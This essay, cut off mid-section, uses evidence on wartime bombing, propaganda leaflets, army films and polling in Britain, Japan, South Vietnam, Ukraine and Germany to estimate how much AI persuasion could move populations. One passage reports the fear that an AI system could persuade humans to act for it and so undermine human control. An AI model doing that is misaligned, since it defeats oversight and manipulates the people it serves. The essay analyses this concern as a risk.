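# What the history of attacks on civilian morale suggests about AI persuasion

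## Morale, mass persuasion and the use of past forecasts

In the 1920s and 1930s, many soldiers, politicians and writers in Europe believed that air raids on cities would break civilians' will to fight within weeks and force governments to make peace. Cities were bombed on an enormous scale in the Second World War, but civilians held out far longer than the forecasters had expected. Some people now make a similar forecast about artificial intelligence (AI), that it will become persuasive enough to change the opinions of a whole population or destroy its morale. Nobody can yet test that forecast in full, but governments spent much of the twentieth century trying to influence populations through bombing and mass persuasion, and researchers measured many of the results. We can use those measurements to estimate how much AI could influence people.

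### What the interwar forecasters expected

The Italian officer Giulio Douhet made the most extreme forecast. In *The Command of the Air*, Douhet (1921) asked readers to imagine a single bombing unit attacking the centre of a large city. About 20 tons of explosive, incendiary and gas bombs fall within a few minutes. Fires spread, gas keeps everyone out of the area, and by the next day life in the city has stopped. He thought the same could happen to ten, twenty or fifty cities in a day, and that the news would make people flee cities not yet bombed. He predicted that civilians would "rise up and demand an end to the war" before their army and navy had time to mobilise. His evidence that people would behave like this was one incident in Brescia. During a funeral for the victims of a much smaller raid, a mourner mistook a bird for an enemy aeroplane, and panic followed.

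Sir Hugh Trenchard had more experience to draw on, having commanded the Independent Force, the British bombers that raided Germany from France in 1918. He went on to lead the Royal Air Force (RAF) through the 1920s. In his despatch of December 1918 (reprinted in Thin, 2008, *The Pre-History of Royal Air Force Area Bombing, 1917-1942*), he put the "moral effect" of bombing, meaning its psychological effect, at twenty times the material effect, but did not show how he had arrived at the ratio. The Spectator (1919) expected most Londoners to agree with him from their own experience.

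In a memorandum of December 1921, which Thin also reprints, the Air Ministry assumed that a future enemy would drop 320 times the weight of bombs that Britain had seen in the last war, without a pause. After "three weeks or a month of such strain", the ministry could hardly imagine the population in anything but a "most demoralised and dangerous condition". It cited a panic of several days in the Midlands in 1916, an informant's account of panic in Cologne, and two letters from Hull, where tens of thousands of people had walked out to the fields at night after a Zeppelin raid in 1915. But it conceded that, apart from the Midlands panic, the effects of the raids on Britain had been "local and momentary". The forecast therefore depended on how people's reactions would change as the bombing grew heavier, and no raid of 1914–18 had been heavy enough to show that.

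Stanley Baldwin, a former Prime Minister who was then a senior member of the cabinet, brought the fear to a wider public. In *A Fear for the Future*, a speech to the House of Commons during a debate on disarmament, Baldwin (1932) warned that bombers could strike any town within reach of an airfield in the first five minutes of a war. "The bomber will always get through", he said, and he asked "Whose morale will be shattered quickest". He argued that aircraft would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so each sector of the defence would contain between ten and several hundred cubic miles of air, and fighters could not search that much cloud. He assumed that morale would shatter, and the only support he offered was the fear that civilians had felt in the last war.

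### How good the evidence was

Historians disagree about how the British public reacted to the raids of 1914–18. According to Gilbert (2005), in *Churchill and Bombing Policy*, German bombers killed 800 civilians in London late in the war and sent 300,000 people "in panic" to the Underground stations. Tami Davis Biddle of the US Army War College, in *Air Power and Warfare* (2019), found that the public was "indignant, not terrorized". People demanded better air defences and retaliation, and nervous officials mistook these demands for panic. Many of those officials had absorbed racist and social Darwinist ideas, which led them to expect that urban labourers, women and Jews would crack first. The number of people in the Underground doesn't show which account is right, because sheltering there is also the sensible thing to do in a raid.

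The evidence from Germany was weaker still. After the Armistice, British and American teams toured the bombed towns to see what the raids had done. *Biplanes and Bombsights* (Williams, 1999) compares their findings with the Air Ministry's final report of January 1920. The Americans visited 140 towns and concluded that German morale "was not sufficiently affected to handicap the enemy's fighting forces". The British teams could not confirm the deep depression that wartime intelligence had described. The ministry's report nevertheless repeated the wartime claims, which came from captured letters and agents. Williams argues that much of what the report called panic was German citizens demanding compensation for their property.

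Trenchard had doubts too. He wrote in his diary that the moral effect "gets less as the little material effect is seen", and that the raids did more to raise British spirits than to lower German ones. In public he kept to the stronger claim, and told a government committee in 1923 that people under enough bombing would "compel the Government to sue for peace". He had a reason to do so, because the army and navy wanted their aircraft back, and the claim that bombing could win wars by breaking morale was the best argument for a separate air force.

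A better forecast was available at the time. Winston Churchill wrote in 1917 that it was "improbable that any terrorization of the civil population" from the air would make a great nation surrender, in a passage quoted by the history website Weapons and Warfare. But by August 1918, Gilbert records, he was urging the French to join in bombing German cities to affect the enemy's morale.

### The forecast about AI

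Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known early forecast about AI persuasion in October 2023. He wrote on social media that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed humans in general intelligence, and that this could "lead to some very strange outcomes" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). Two years later, in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), he explained why he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about it taking over deliberately.

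*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the fear that an AI that can talk people into beliefs or actions could threaten elections and democratic institutions. People also fear that it could threaten human control of AI, because a system that cannot yet act in the world on its own could persuade humans to act for it. Tadepalli doubts that much of this is happening. He argues that AI now beats expert human persuaders in experiments, but that its effects on real elections and on social media are hard to find.

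Altman's prediction is about skill at persuasion, and a system could have that skill without changing how a population thinks and acts. To do that, it must also reach most of the population and hold people's attention while rivals argue the other side. The changes in opinion must last, and at least some of them must affect how people vote, work or obey. The interwar forecast had a similar gap between what aircraft could do and what governments would do. Everything in between depended on how civilians would react, and the forecasters knew very little about that.

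### Morale, persuasion and coercion

"Morale" can mean people's attitudes or their conduct, and the two can change independently. Morale as attitude is what people feel and believe about a war or a cause, such as whether they hope for victory, trust their leaders or want to give up. The British Ministry of Information's *Daily Report on Morale* (1940) for 17 August described attitudes. It found that heavier raids had left confidence higher, opinion "stiffer" and a "feeling of growing exhilaration". Morale as conduct is what people do, such as whether they go to work, stay away, desert, obey or revolt. The letters from Hull were about conduct, and the people who slept in the fields may have wanted to win the war as much as anyone.

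A worker can lose all hope of victory and still go to work because he needs the wage or fears the police. Biddle makes this point about Nazi Germany, where the nearby Gestapo could outweigh the pressure from Allied bombing. The bombing lowered many Germans' spirits but didn't cause a revolt. Researchers who measure only attitudes will therefore overestimate how much an attack on morale achieves, though they may miss its effect if they measure only conduct.

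A morale attack is an attempt to weaken a population's will to continue, through violence, messages or both. Mass persuasion is an attempt to change a large population's views or actions through messages, for any purpose. A leaflet that urges enemy soldiers to desert is both. A bombing raid can be a morale attack without carrying a message, and an election advertisement is mass persuasion that usually has nothing to do with anyone's will to fight.

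Persuasion also differs from coercion. A persuader changes what people believe or want, while a coercer changes the consequences of acting on the beliefs they already have. Biddle takes her account of coercion from the economist Thomas Schelling, who contrasted it with brute force. An army that occupies a country uses brute force and needs no cooperation from the enemy. Bombers cannot occupy a country, so bombing works only if somebody on the ground decides to give in. In the interwar theory, civilians had to turn on their government, and the government had to yield to them.

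The relevance of the bombing record to AI depends on whether a system persuades people or coerces them. A system that argues with people is persuading them, and the record bears on that only indirectly, as evidence of how populations hold up under pressure. The record is more relevant when a system coerces people by sending them threats that they believe.

The measurements come from three bodies of research. Government bombing surveys, carried out during and after the Second World War, recorded how civilians felt and behaved under air attack. Studies of wartime propaganda estimate how broadcasts and leaflets affected the people who received them. Research on media and election campaigns measures how news, advertising and canvassing change opinions and votes, mostly in peacetime. The wartime evidence is the most limited. In VoxEU's *How Allied bombing and propaganda undermined German morale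 during WWII*, Adena and colleagues write that how to break an enemy's morale is an open question, and that there are many case studies but little systematic data.

### Percentage points, standard deviations and the persuasion rate

These studies report their results in different units that are easy to confuse. If support for a party rises from 40% to 42% of voters, it has risen by 2 percentage points. Many experiments instead ask people to place their view on a scale from 0 to 100, and report how many points the average moves. A 5-point move on this scale does not mean that 5% of people changed sides. The average rises by 5 points if everyone moves from 60 to 65, which takes nobody across the midpoint, and also if everyone moves from 48 to 53, which takes everyone across it.

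Other studies report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely a group's answers spread around their average. Researchers divide an effect by the standard deviation to compare studies that use different scales. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 5 points.

None of these units takes account of exposure, meaning how many people receive a message and how often. A weak message that everybody hears can move a population as much as a strong one that few people hear. Economists therefore often use the persuasion rate, the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, whom it changes:

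persuasion rate = change in the outcome ÷ (change in exposure × share not already convinced)

Suppose a new radio signal raises the share of people who listen to a station from 10% to 50%, and support for the station's cause rises from 40% to 42%. In a town of 1,000 people, the signal adds 400 listeners. About 60% of them, or 240, did not already support the cause. The cause gains 20 supporters, so the persuasion rate is 20 out of 240, or about 8%. In the formula, this is 0.02 / (0.4 × 0.6).

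The calculation is valid only if the signal caused the whole change, so researchers must compare places that received the signal with similar places that did not. The result is also a net figure, because any listeners the broadcasts put off cancel out some of those they persuaded.

The same rate can change support by very different amounts, depending on how many people hear the message. With a rate of 8%, a signal that raised listening by only 4 percentage points would add 0.2 percentage points of support. In an experiment where everybody in one group hears the message and nobody in the other does, it would add 5 percentage points. Experiments on AI persuasion are usually closer to the second case, because the participants have agreed to take part in the conversation. A forecast for a country based on their results also needs an estimate of how many people would have such conversations outside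 an experiment.

### What the past can and cannot settle

Calibrating a forecast means adjusting it in light of how comparable cases turned out. Those cases can supply a starting estimate, such as the range of persuasion rates that earlier media achieved. They can also show how the audience, the messenger and the competition differed between large effects and small ones. If a use of AI shares the conditions that accompanied large effects, the estimate for that use should go up.

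The history of attacks on civilian morale cannot prove anything about a new technology. The interwar forecasters also reasoned from the past. They had the light, scattered raids of one war, picked the ones that had frightened people, and assumed that far heavier, continuous bombing would cause a far greater collapse. A sceptic about AI could make the same mistake in the other direction, since the failure of one forecast about bombers is a single case, and bombing does not work by arguing with people. The air theorists were also right about some things. Biddle credits the American airman Billy Mitchell with foreseeing that air forces would have to fight each other for control of the sky, and she agrees with Douhet that the side that wins that fight has an immense advantage.

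Technology can also change after a forecast is made. Baldwin's geometric argument was reasonable in 1932, before defenders could use radar to locate incoming aircraft. In March 1936 a member of parliament asked Baldwin, by then Prime Minister again, whether better defences had proved his statement wrong. He said only that "valuable progress has been made", according to *Air Defence* in Hansard, the official record of debates. AI could likewise become unexpectedly better at persuasion, or audiences could learn to ignore it. Where AI does something that no broadcaster could do, such as holding a separate conversation with each of several million people, the historical figures are only a first guess that experiments on AI itself have to correct.

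## How bombed populations reacted

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), which studied civilians across western and southern Germany, found that bombing made Germans lose hope of victory and want the war to end, but that most of them kept working. Germany was a police state that was losing a war, so other populations might have reacted differently. Britain, Japan, South Vietnam and Ukraine had different governments and different prospects of winning, and were not bombed equally heavily. Neither of the usual assumptions about bombing fits all four. One is that it breaks a population's will, as the interwar forecasters assumed, and the other is that it unites the population against the attacker, which political scientists call a rally effect.

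### Britain

German raids killed more than 40,000 British civilians between September 1940 and May 1941. To study their effects, the Ministry of Home Security funded a research unit at Oxford under the anatomist Solly Zuckerman. *War on fear* (Burney, 2012) describes how Zuckerman's early war work helped turn civilian fear into something scientists could investigate.

Zuckerman and the physicist J. D. Bernal surveyed two bombed cities, Hull and Birmingham. Their *Note on the sociological effect of the air raids* (1942) put the dead in Birmingham at 2,000, or 0.2% of the population, and the seriously damaged houses at 18,000. It described the interference with work and morale as low. The full report, the Ministry of Home Security's *Quantitative study of the total effects of air-raids* (1942), followed a day later, on 8 April, and found no panic in either city.

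Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, wrote to Churchill on 30 March 1942 that people seemed to mind losing their homes more than losing friends or even relatives. Hull had shown signs of strain after raids that demolished a tenth of its houses, and he calculated that the RAF could do ten times as much harm to each of 58 German towns. He had little doubt that this would break the people's spirit.

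Like the Air Ministry in 1921, Cherwell assumed that a modest reaction would become a collapse if the bombing grew heavier. The researchers had no data on a town with ten times Hull's damage, and Zuckerman later objected to how Cherwell had used their work. The Allies went on to destroy or badly damage about a fifth of all homes in Germany and make 7.5 million people homeless, but this did not cause the collapse that Cherwell had predicted.

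The study probably had less influence than its reputation suggests. The RAF had received its order to attack the morale of German civilians in February 1942, so Cherwell was defending an existing policy. The archive's catalogue entry for the Ministry of Home Security's *Casualty surveys on air raids in Birmingham and Hull* nevertheless describes the operations against German towns as a result of the findings.

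British officials were meanwhile changing what they meant by morale. Robert Mackay's *Half the Battle* (2002) describes the change at Home Intelligence, the government unit that monitored public feeling. By October 1941 its director, Stephen Taylor, wanted to judge morale by what people did. This changed how officials understood places like Hull, where thousands of people left each night in 1941 to sleep in the countryside. Officials had first taken this "trekking" as a sign of weak morale, but most trekkers came back in the morning and went to work.

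Later historians questioned the popular picture of a cheerful, united country. In *The Myth of the Blitz* (1991), Angus Calder argued that wartime propaganda had helped to create this picture, and he described the fear, looting and class resentment missing from it. Mackay accepts much of this evidence but concludes that most civilians stayed committed to the war. Britain was never bombed as heavily as Germany or Japan, however, so we can't tell from the British case what much heavier bombing would have done to morale.

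Many Britons had held out under bombing themselves but still expected Germans to crack. A Home Intelligence report in *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46* describes the public reaction to a raid which, judging by the date, must be the RAF's thousand-bomber attack on Cologne in May 1942. The raid was "undoubtedly the most stimulating event for many months", and people's confidence also drew on a belief that German morale was unsteady. Ash, in *Terror Targeting* (1999), a study of morale for American airmen, points out that bombing Germany could raise Allied morale by satisfying a desire for retribution. A government can therefore have a reason to keep attacking enemy morale even when the attacks are failing to break it.

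### Japan

After Japan surrendered, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey interviewed about 3,000 Japanese civilians. Its staff used the answers to estimate how many had expected defeat at different points in the war.

| Date | Share expecting defeat | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 1944 | 2% | American troops had landed on Saipan, in the Mariana Islands |
| December 1944 | 10% | Bombers based in the Marianas had begun to raid Japan, and Japan was losing the Philippines |
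| March 1945 | 19% | Night fire raids had begun, and the government had cut the food ration |
| June 1945 | 46% | Fire raids had burned the largest cities, and Okinawa had fallen |
| August 1945, just before the surrender | 68% | The Soviet Union had entered the war, and atomic bombs had hit Hiroshima and Nagasaki |

Over half of those who had come to expect defeat gave air attacks other than the atomic bombs as the main reason, and about a third gave military defeats. Of all those interviewed, 64% said they had reached a point before the surrender where they felt personally unable to go on with the war.

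The American occupiers collected these memories from people who already knew how the war had ended. Some may have dated their doubts too early, or told the Americans what they thought the Americans wanted to hear. The raids also coincided with hunger and defeats at the front, and people could not easily separate them. Bombers could reach Tokyo in large numbers only because Japan had lost the Marianas, so the raids frightened people and were also evidence that the war was going badly.

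Of all the cases here, then, Japan best fits the claim that bombing breaks people's morale, as far as attitudes go. People's conduct fits the claim less well. About a quarter of the people in the cities fled or moved to the countryside, and absence from work rose, but there was no revolt, which the Survey credited to the police and to traditions of obedience. People blamed their military and civilian leaders, but the Emperor largely escaped criticism.

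A handful of men decided whether Japan would surrender. On 9 August 1945 the six members of the Supreme War Council split evenly. Three would accept the Allied terms if the Emperor kept his position, while the others also wanted to limit any occupation and to let Japan disarm its own forces and try its own war criminals. The Emperor broke the deadlock that night, and most Japanese learned of the surrender when they heard him on the radio on 15 August. Some leaders feared that hardship would lead to unrest, so the public mood may have had some influence. But Douhet's prediction that civilians would force their government to make peace did not come true in Japan.

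Ash notes that civilians under dictatorships and democracies showed similar levels of morale in the Second World War. He attributes this to unity of purpose and confidence in leaders, and argues that bombing cities mostly damaged living conditions rather than these. His explanation fits Britain well but not Japan in the summer of 1945, when people were still turning up for work even though confidence had collapsed.

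### South Vietnam

In Germany and Japan, bombing was so widespread and coincided with so many defeats that researchers can't isolate its effect. They can come much closer in South Vietnam, where the United States bombed its own ally's territory to defeat the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas who lived among the rural population. It dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every inhabitant.

Commanders sent aircraft to places where the insurgency was already growing, so simple comparisons of bombed and unbombed places would mislead. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, used declassified Air Force histories to avoid this problem. A computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score between 1 and 5, with lower scores for less secure hamlets, and rounded it to the nearest whole number before printing it. A hamlet that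 scored 2.49 appeared as a 2 and one that scored 2.51 as a 3, although they were almost equally secure. Strike planners saw only the printed number, and hamlets just below a rounding threshold were more likely to be bombed than those just above it.

Dell and Querubin could therefore compare hamlets that differed in little except which side of a threshold they fell on. Hamlets on the two sides had been similar before the computer scored them, and they did not differ in a 1969 pilot, when the computer produced scores that nobody sent out. The economists also found no evidence that commanders systematically used the scores to decide where to send troops.

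Bombing strengthened the Viet Cong. Going from no strikes to the average level made a village 27 percentage points more likely to have a guerrilla squad, compared with a sample average of 38%. It also made the Viet Cong's political branch 25 points more likely to be active and a Viet Cong attack 9 points more likely. The local government became 25 points less likely to collect taxes, and participation in non-communist civic groups fell by 13 points. Each of these changes also lowered the hamlet's next score, which made further bombing more likely.

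A second comparison in the same paper gives similar results. The US Marines, who ran the northernmost military region, put soldiers into villages and paid for development projects, while the US Army relied on firepower in the neighboring region. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks, and people there had better opinions of the United States and the South Vietnamese government. Dell and Querubin can't rule out that other differences between the two services contributed.

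The result doesn't hold for every insurgency. Dell and Querubin cite a 2009 study by the political scientist Jason Lyall, who compared villages in Chechnya shelled by Russian artillery with similar villages that weren't shelled. Insurgent attacks fell substantially after the shelling. Lyall argued that the choice of villages was close to random, partly because the gunners were often drunk.

Dell and Querubin's figures mostly measure what people did, and South Vietnamese villagers had choices that a factory worker in Osaka did not. Bombing gave the villagers a reason to oppose the government, and they could act on it by joining a Viet Cong guerrilla squad, feeding one, or no longer cooperating with officials.

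### Ukraine

Russia has attacked Ukrainian cities with missiles and drones since 2022. That year, 73% of Ukrainians said that Ukraine should fight until it won, and 22% wanted to negotiate an end to the war as soon as possible. By July 2025 the figures were 24% and 69%, according to Gallup's *Ukrainian Support for War Effort Collapses* (2025). They were 24% and 66% in April 2026, according to Gallup's *Ukrainians Sour on U.S. Leadership* (2026). If the unity of 2022 was a rally effect, most of it had disappeared within three years. Support for fighting on fell in every region and demographic group, so local bombing alone is unlikely to explain the change.

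The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) instead asks how much longer people are ready to endure the war. Fornusek's *Ukrainians grow skeptical about swift end to war, determined to fight on* (2026) reports that the share answering "as long as necessary" rose from 54% in March 2025 to 65% in January 2026, a cold month when Russian strikes had already destroyed much of the energy system. The share was still 62–63% in October 2026, but Grushetskyi's *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace* (2026) reports that it had fallen to 55% in KIIS's newest poll, from 21 November to 2 December. Most who left this group became undecided. In Kyiv, the share fell from 76% to 63% and the undecided rose from 7% to 22%, according to h.ua's *Готовність терпіти війну знизилася до 55%* (2026).

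The Gallup and KIIS results are compatible, because someone can want talks now and still refuse to give in. KIIS tested this in August and September 2026 by asking what Ukraine should do if Russia cut off electricity, heating and sewage in winter. *Ukraine's actions in the event of Russian attempts* (Grushetskyi, 2026) reports that 77% wanted to continue armed resistance, and 12% would have met any Russian demand, even one that amounted to defeat. When KIIS asked a similar question in October 2022, 86% chose to fight on and 10% chose negotiations. Because the 2022 alternative was much milder, involving only possible concessions, resolve has probably fallen by more than 9 points.

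Grushetskyi also sees evidence that the attacks backfired. During a campaign of ballistic missile strikes on Kyiv, the share of the city's residents ready to endure as long as necessary rose from 61% in April 2026 to 69% in July and August. But *Russian strikes on Ukraine, Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries* (Grushetskyi, 2026) reports larger rises elsewhere over the same months, from 49% to 60% in the west and from 46% to 62% in the centre and north. Something that affected the whole country would explain this better than the strikes on Kyiv. Diplomacy is one possible cause, since *Most Ukrainians reject giving Russia all of Donbas* (Mukhina, 2026) links the high October figure to American pressure on Ukraine as well as to Russian strikes. The strikes did not break Kyiv's resolve that summer, but the evidence that they strengthened it is weak.

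All these figures come from a population that is hard to poll. KIIS calls random mobile numbers in government-controlled territory, so it misses people under occupation and those who have left the country. Refugees are hard to reach by other means too. For OPORA's *Social cohesion in Ukrainian society*, researchers made 249,878 contact attempts in April 2025 and got 411 completed questionnaires from people who had moved to Europe since the invasion.

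The people who do respond may also be unusual. Rickard, Toal and Bakke tracked the same Ukrainians from before the invasion and found that participation in wartime surveys was related to support for NATO membership in 2019. Some respondents may also hide their views. When KIIS asked whether people answer polls sincerely, 52% said yes and 24% said no, Interfax-Ukraine reported. These problems could distort the level of support in any one poll by several points. They are unlikely to explain the 49-point fall in Gallup's series, but they are a reason for caution about the recent fall of 7 or 8 points in the KIIS series, and even more about the figures for single cities.

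### Which conditions separate the outcomes

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape compared more than thirty air campaigns from 1917 to 1991 to see when bombing makes governments concede. He counted a campaign as a success only if the target government gave in while it could still fight. Germany in 1945 is a failure by this standard because Allied armies had to conquer it. Japan counts as a success, but Pape credits its surrender to the naval blockade and the Soviet attack, which left Japan's leaders with no hope of defeating an invasion. He concluded that bombing makes governments concede when it ruins their military plans, and rarely by hurting civilians.

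Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested this statistically in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001), using cases up to 1999. They counted a campaign as successful if the target accepted the attacker's demands. Success was more likely when the target's military was vulnerable and less likely when the attacker demanded a change of leadership. The vulnerability of the target's civilians made no difference. Neither study measured morale. A campaign that left the population in despair would count as a failure if the government still refused the demands, so the results are evidence about coercion and only weak evidence of what civilians felt.

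One important condition is whether civilians think their side can still win. In 1940 the RAF was still fighting over Britain, and Britons could treat the raids as something to survive until the war turned. By 1945 the Japanese had little reason to expect the war to turn. But hope of victory can't be the only thing that keeps people going. Most Ukrainians stopped wanting to fight until victory, but most still rejected defeat.

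The harm people expect from surrender helps to explain that. In its newest poll, KIIS randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a deal in which Russia would gain all of Donbas, the eastern region it partly occupies. With unspecified American and European guarantees, 33% would accept the deal. Only 19% would accept if Ukraine had to withdraw first and the American guarantees excluded troops, air cover and free weapons. If Western troops arrived first, with a duty to repel any new attack, 42% would accept. All three groups were living through the same bombardment, but acceptance varied by 23 percentage points depending on the terms alone. That is about three times the recent fall in readiness to endure the war.

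People's reactions also depend on whom they blame. Dell and Querubin reproduce a leaflet, dropped by the South Vietnamese government, that called the bombing regrettable and told villagers to ask the Viet Cong to leave. Many villagers evidently blamed the government and the Americans anyway. Ukrainians have an obvious attacker to blame, and Gallup found in 2025 that 1% of them approved of Russia's leadership. Trust in their own leaders still makes a difference. When KIIS asked about a winter without power, 89% of those who trusted President Zelensky wanted to keep resisting, compared with 65% of those who did not.

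Finally, despair affects a war only if people can act on it. Japanese civilians had no vote on the surrender and no organised opposition to join, while South Vietnamese villagers could change who controlled their village. Five populations are too few to show which condition matters most, particularly because Germans and Japanese lost hope of victory under governments they could not remove. A better test would be a population that no longer expected to win but could still press its government for peace. Ukraine since 2025 comes closest. Most people there want negotiations but still reject giving up Donbas.

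## When wartime broadcasts and leaflets worked

People in a bombed city learn how the war is going from the bombing itself, because they can see that enemy aircraft got through. Any estimate of what wartime messages achieved therefore has to separate their effect from that of the events they described. It also has to distinguish between informing people of facts they didn't know, persuading them to judge familiar facts differently, and coordinating people who are already willing to act by telling them when, where or how. Governments put much of their wartime messaging effort into persuasion, which usually achieved the least of the three.

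### What army films taught American soldiers

The US Army ran the most carefully controlled tests, using its own soldiers as subjects. During the Second World War it showed them *Why We Fight*, a series of films explaining the reasons for the war. The psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield compared men who had seen a film with similar men who had not. They summarised the results for the Social Science Research Council in 1949, shortly before publishing them as a book, *Experiments on Mass Communication*. The films greatly increased the men's factual knowledge. *The Battle of Britain*, for example, taught them how the RAF had held off the German air force. But the films had a smaller effect on the men's opinions, and little or none on their motivation to fight.

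The psychologists tested one film's audience again after a long interval. The men had forgotten many of the facts, but some of the changes in their opinions had lasted and a few had grown.

Another experiment compared a one-sided argument on a controversial question with a version that included some opposing arguments. The two-sided version worked better on men who had disagreed at the start, and on men with more schooling or higher test scores. It worked worst on less able men who already agreed, and may have put a few of them off. Enemy soldiers and civilians mostly start out disagreeing, so a propagandist should do better by conceding a few points to them.

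These soldiers had to watch the films, which came from their own side. If the films still did not change their motivation, an enemy's leaflet was much less likely to. But many of the men may already have accepted the case for the war, in which case the films could have done little to persuade them further.

### Why German soldiers kept fighting

The sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz used interrogations and monthly polls of prisoners to study why the German army fought so stubbornly when it was losing. Their article, *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II*, came out in 1948, and Wilbur Schramm (1954) reprinted it in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*. They wrote that Nazi convictions sustained the army "only to a very slight extent" (quoted in Library of Social Science's *Great Authors on World War II*, 2016). It depended more on the "primary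 group", the few comrades a man lived and fought beside, under sergeants and junior officers he trusted. While that group gave him company, respect and protection, he fought on, whatever his politics.

The German prisoners surveyed knew and cared little about the wider war. Of 140 captured on 23 and 24 December 1944, a week into Germany's last great offensive in the west, only 35% had heard of the offensive and 7% thought it important. In September 1944, more than half of another 634 prisoners believed that Germany was losing or were unsure who would win, but only 5% said they worried about anything beyond personal or family problems. Of 53 actual and potential deserters in the Mediterranean, only one gave a political reason.

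The leaflets certainly reached German troops. In most periods after the Normandy landings, 60–80% of prisoners said they had seen one. In Normandy itself up to 90% had read them, and the Germans there still fought hard. Interrogators questioned 150 men captured in October 1944 from a group that had fought obstinately. Of these men, 65% had seen leaflets, and most of those who had seen them claimed to believe them. About forty explained what they meant. Five said the leaflets had helped them and their comrades to surrender. Seven had believed the leaflets but felt powerless to act, and eight would never have considered deserting. Another 22 said events had proved the leaflets right, but implied this had made little difference to them in battle.

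Prisoners mostly remembered what concerned their own survival:

| What prisoners remembered from leaflets | 15–31 December 1944 (60 prisoners) | 1–15 February 1945 (135 prisoners) |
|---|---|---|
| Good treatment and survival through surrender | 63% | 76% |
| Military news | 15% | 30% |
| Germany's hopeless strategic position | 13% | 26% |
| A hopeless local position | 3% | 7% |
| Attacks on German leaders | 7% | 8% |

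These figures leave out prisoners who remembered nothing, and men who had just surrendered had a special reason to remember promises about surrender. Still, the Allies devoted a vast amount of space to attacking Nazi leaders, and few prisoners recalled that material.

Appeals worked much better once a unit had broken up. During the advance to the Rhine in 1945, a psychological warfare team with the US Fourth Armored Division used loudspeakers to take more than 500 prisoners in four days. The team described the local situation to men who had lost contact with their units, explained how to surrender, and arranged for the Americans to stop firing while the men surrendered. Leaflets dropped on larger cut-off units worked less well, because those units were usually still intact and nobody could arrange a ceasefire.

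Shils and Janowitz admitted that the research behind their argument lacked scientific rigour. It relied on what prisoners told their captors, and some of the figures suggest that political loyalty mattered. In nearly every poll between the Normandy landings and January 1945, over 60% of prisoners expressed confidence in Hitler. In March 1945 only a tenth thought Germany had any chance of success, but a third still trusted him. Many assumed that he must have a good reason for continuing the war. Shils and Janowitz attributed this trust to a need for a strong protector, but it still kept men fighting for a political leader.

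The most influential criticism came later from the historian Omer Bartov, who argued that losses on the Eastern Front destroyed small units too quickly for loyalty to old comrades to have held the army together there. He gave more weight to Nazi beliefs and savage discipline. Soldiers who had probably heard more Nazi propaganda were also more likely to win medals for bravery, so the claim that ideology hardly mattered is too strong. The evidence that appeals succeeded after units broke up is better, although those units had also just lost a battle. The loudspeakers probably helped men who already wanted to surrender do so more quickly and safely.

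### What made a leaflet believable

Martin Herz, who became the chief leaflet writer at Allied headquarters in Europe, learned that a true message could still fail. *Some Psychological Lessons From Leaflet Propaganda in World War II* (Herz, 1949) describes a leaflet with genuine photographs of captured Germans playing billiards and listening to the radio in Allied prison camps. His team in Italy tested the leaflet on German prisoners. The prisoners were friendly and already well treated, but they refused to believe it, and the team threw the whole shipment away. German soldiers also laughed at the true claim that prisoners in America got eggs for breakfast. The writers switched to the slogan "It's no fun being a prisoner-of-war!" and described captivity as grim but better than death.

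A false prediction did more lasting harm. When the Allies landed at Anzio in January 1944, they dropped leaflets on the main Italian front announcing a battle to encircle the Germans and saying their retreat was blocked. The Germans contained the landing and gleefully reprinted the leaflet. Herz concluded that propagandists should admit defeats and avoid forecasts, because an army can recover its reputation by winning the next battle, but people who catch a propagandist in a falsehood may not believe him again.

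Herz also thought it was a mistake to demand things that the audience could not do. In 1941 and 1942, Soviet leaflets told German soldiers at the front to save Germany by overthrowing Hitler. The soldiers had no way to do this, and Herz believed that the demand stiffened German morale. He heard this from Austrian Communists who had worked on the Soviet campaign, so it is only an informed opinion.

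The most successful Allied leaflet was a safe-conduct pass, which instructed Allied soldiers to treat the bearer well. Its writers kept revising it after talking to prisoners. By the sixth printing they had moved the German text above the English, added General Eisenhower's signature and printed his name beside it, because Germans couldn't read his handwriting. They also changed the colour from green to red, to make the pass easier to spot on the ground. Shils and Janowitz found that in one sector, where the pass lacked the signature, German soldiers doubted it was real.

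Herz ranked another leaflet second. Its writers praised the Germans' courage and blamed their defeats on a shortage of tanks, aircraft and artillery, an explanation many Germans already believed. The writers listed the steps for surrendering on the back and left the decision to the reader.

Herz judged leaflets mainly by how many prisoners carried or remembered them. He was assessing his own department's work, and he had no comparison with units that had received no leaflets. A man who had already decided to surrender would naturally pick up a safe-conduct pass, so finding one on a prisoner shows that it was useful to him but doesn't prove that it changed his mind.

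### Bombing and BBC radio in Germany

*Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2020) came closer to measuring what would have happened without the messages. It studies treason trials held in 1943 and 1944 before the People's Court, which the Nazis had set up for political crimes. The cases ranged from defeatist remarks and anti-Nazi flyers to the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler. In VoxEU, the four economists count 640 cases and about 2,000 defendants, which they matched with bombing records for 1,024 places.

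As in South Vietnam, comparing bombed and unbombed places would mislead, because the Allies targeted big industrial cities, which may have had more opponents of the regime even without the bombing. The economists therefore looked for differences in bombing caused by something unrelated to local politics.

They first used the range of the American B-17 bomber, which could carry a full load about 985 km from its bases in eastern England. The Allies bombed 53% of the 875 places within that distance and only 14 of the 149 places beyond it. About 94% of resistance took place within range, but 85% of the places were within range too. Places within about 170 km of the limit on either side provide better evidence. Bombing and resistance both fell sharply at the limit, while measures such as income and the Nazi vote in 1933 did not. From this comparison they estimated that doubling the tonnage of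 bombs led to about 12% more resistance cases.

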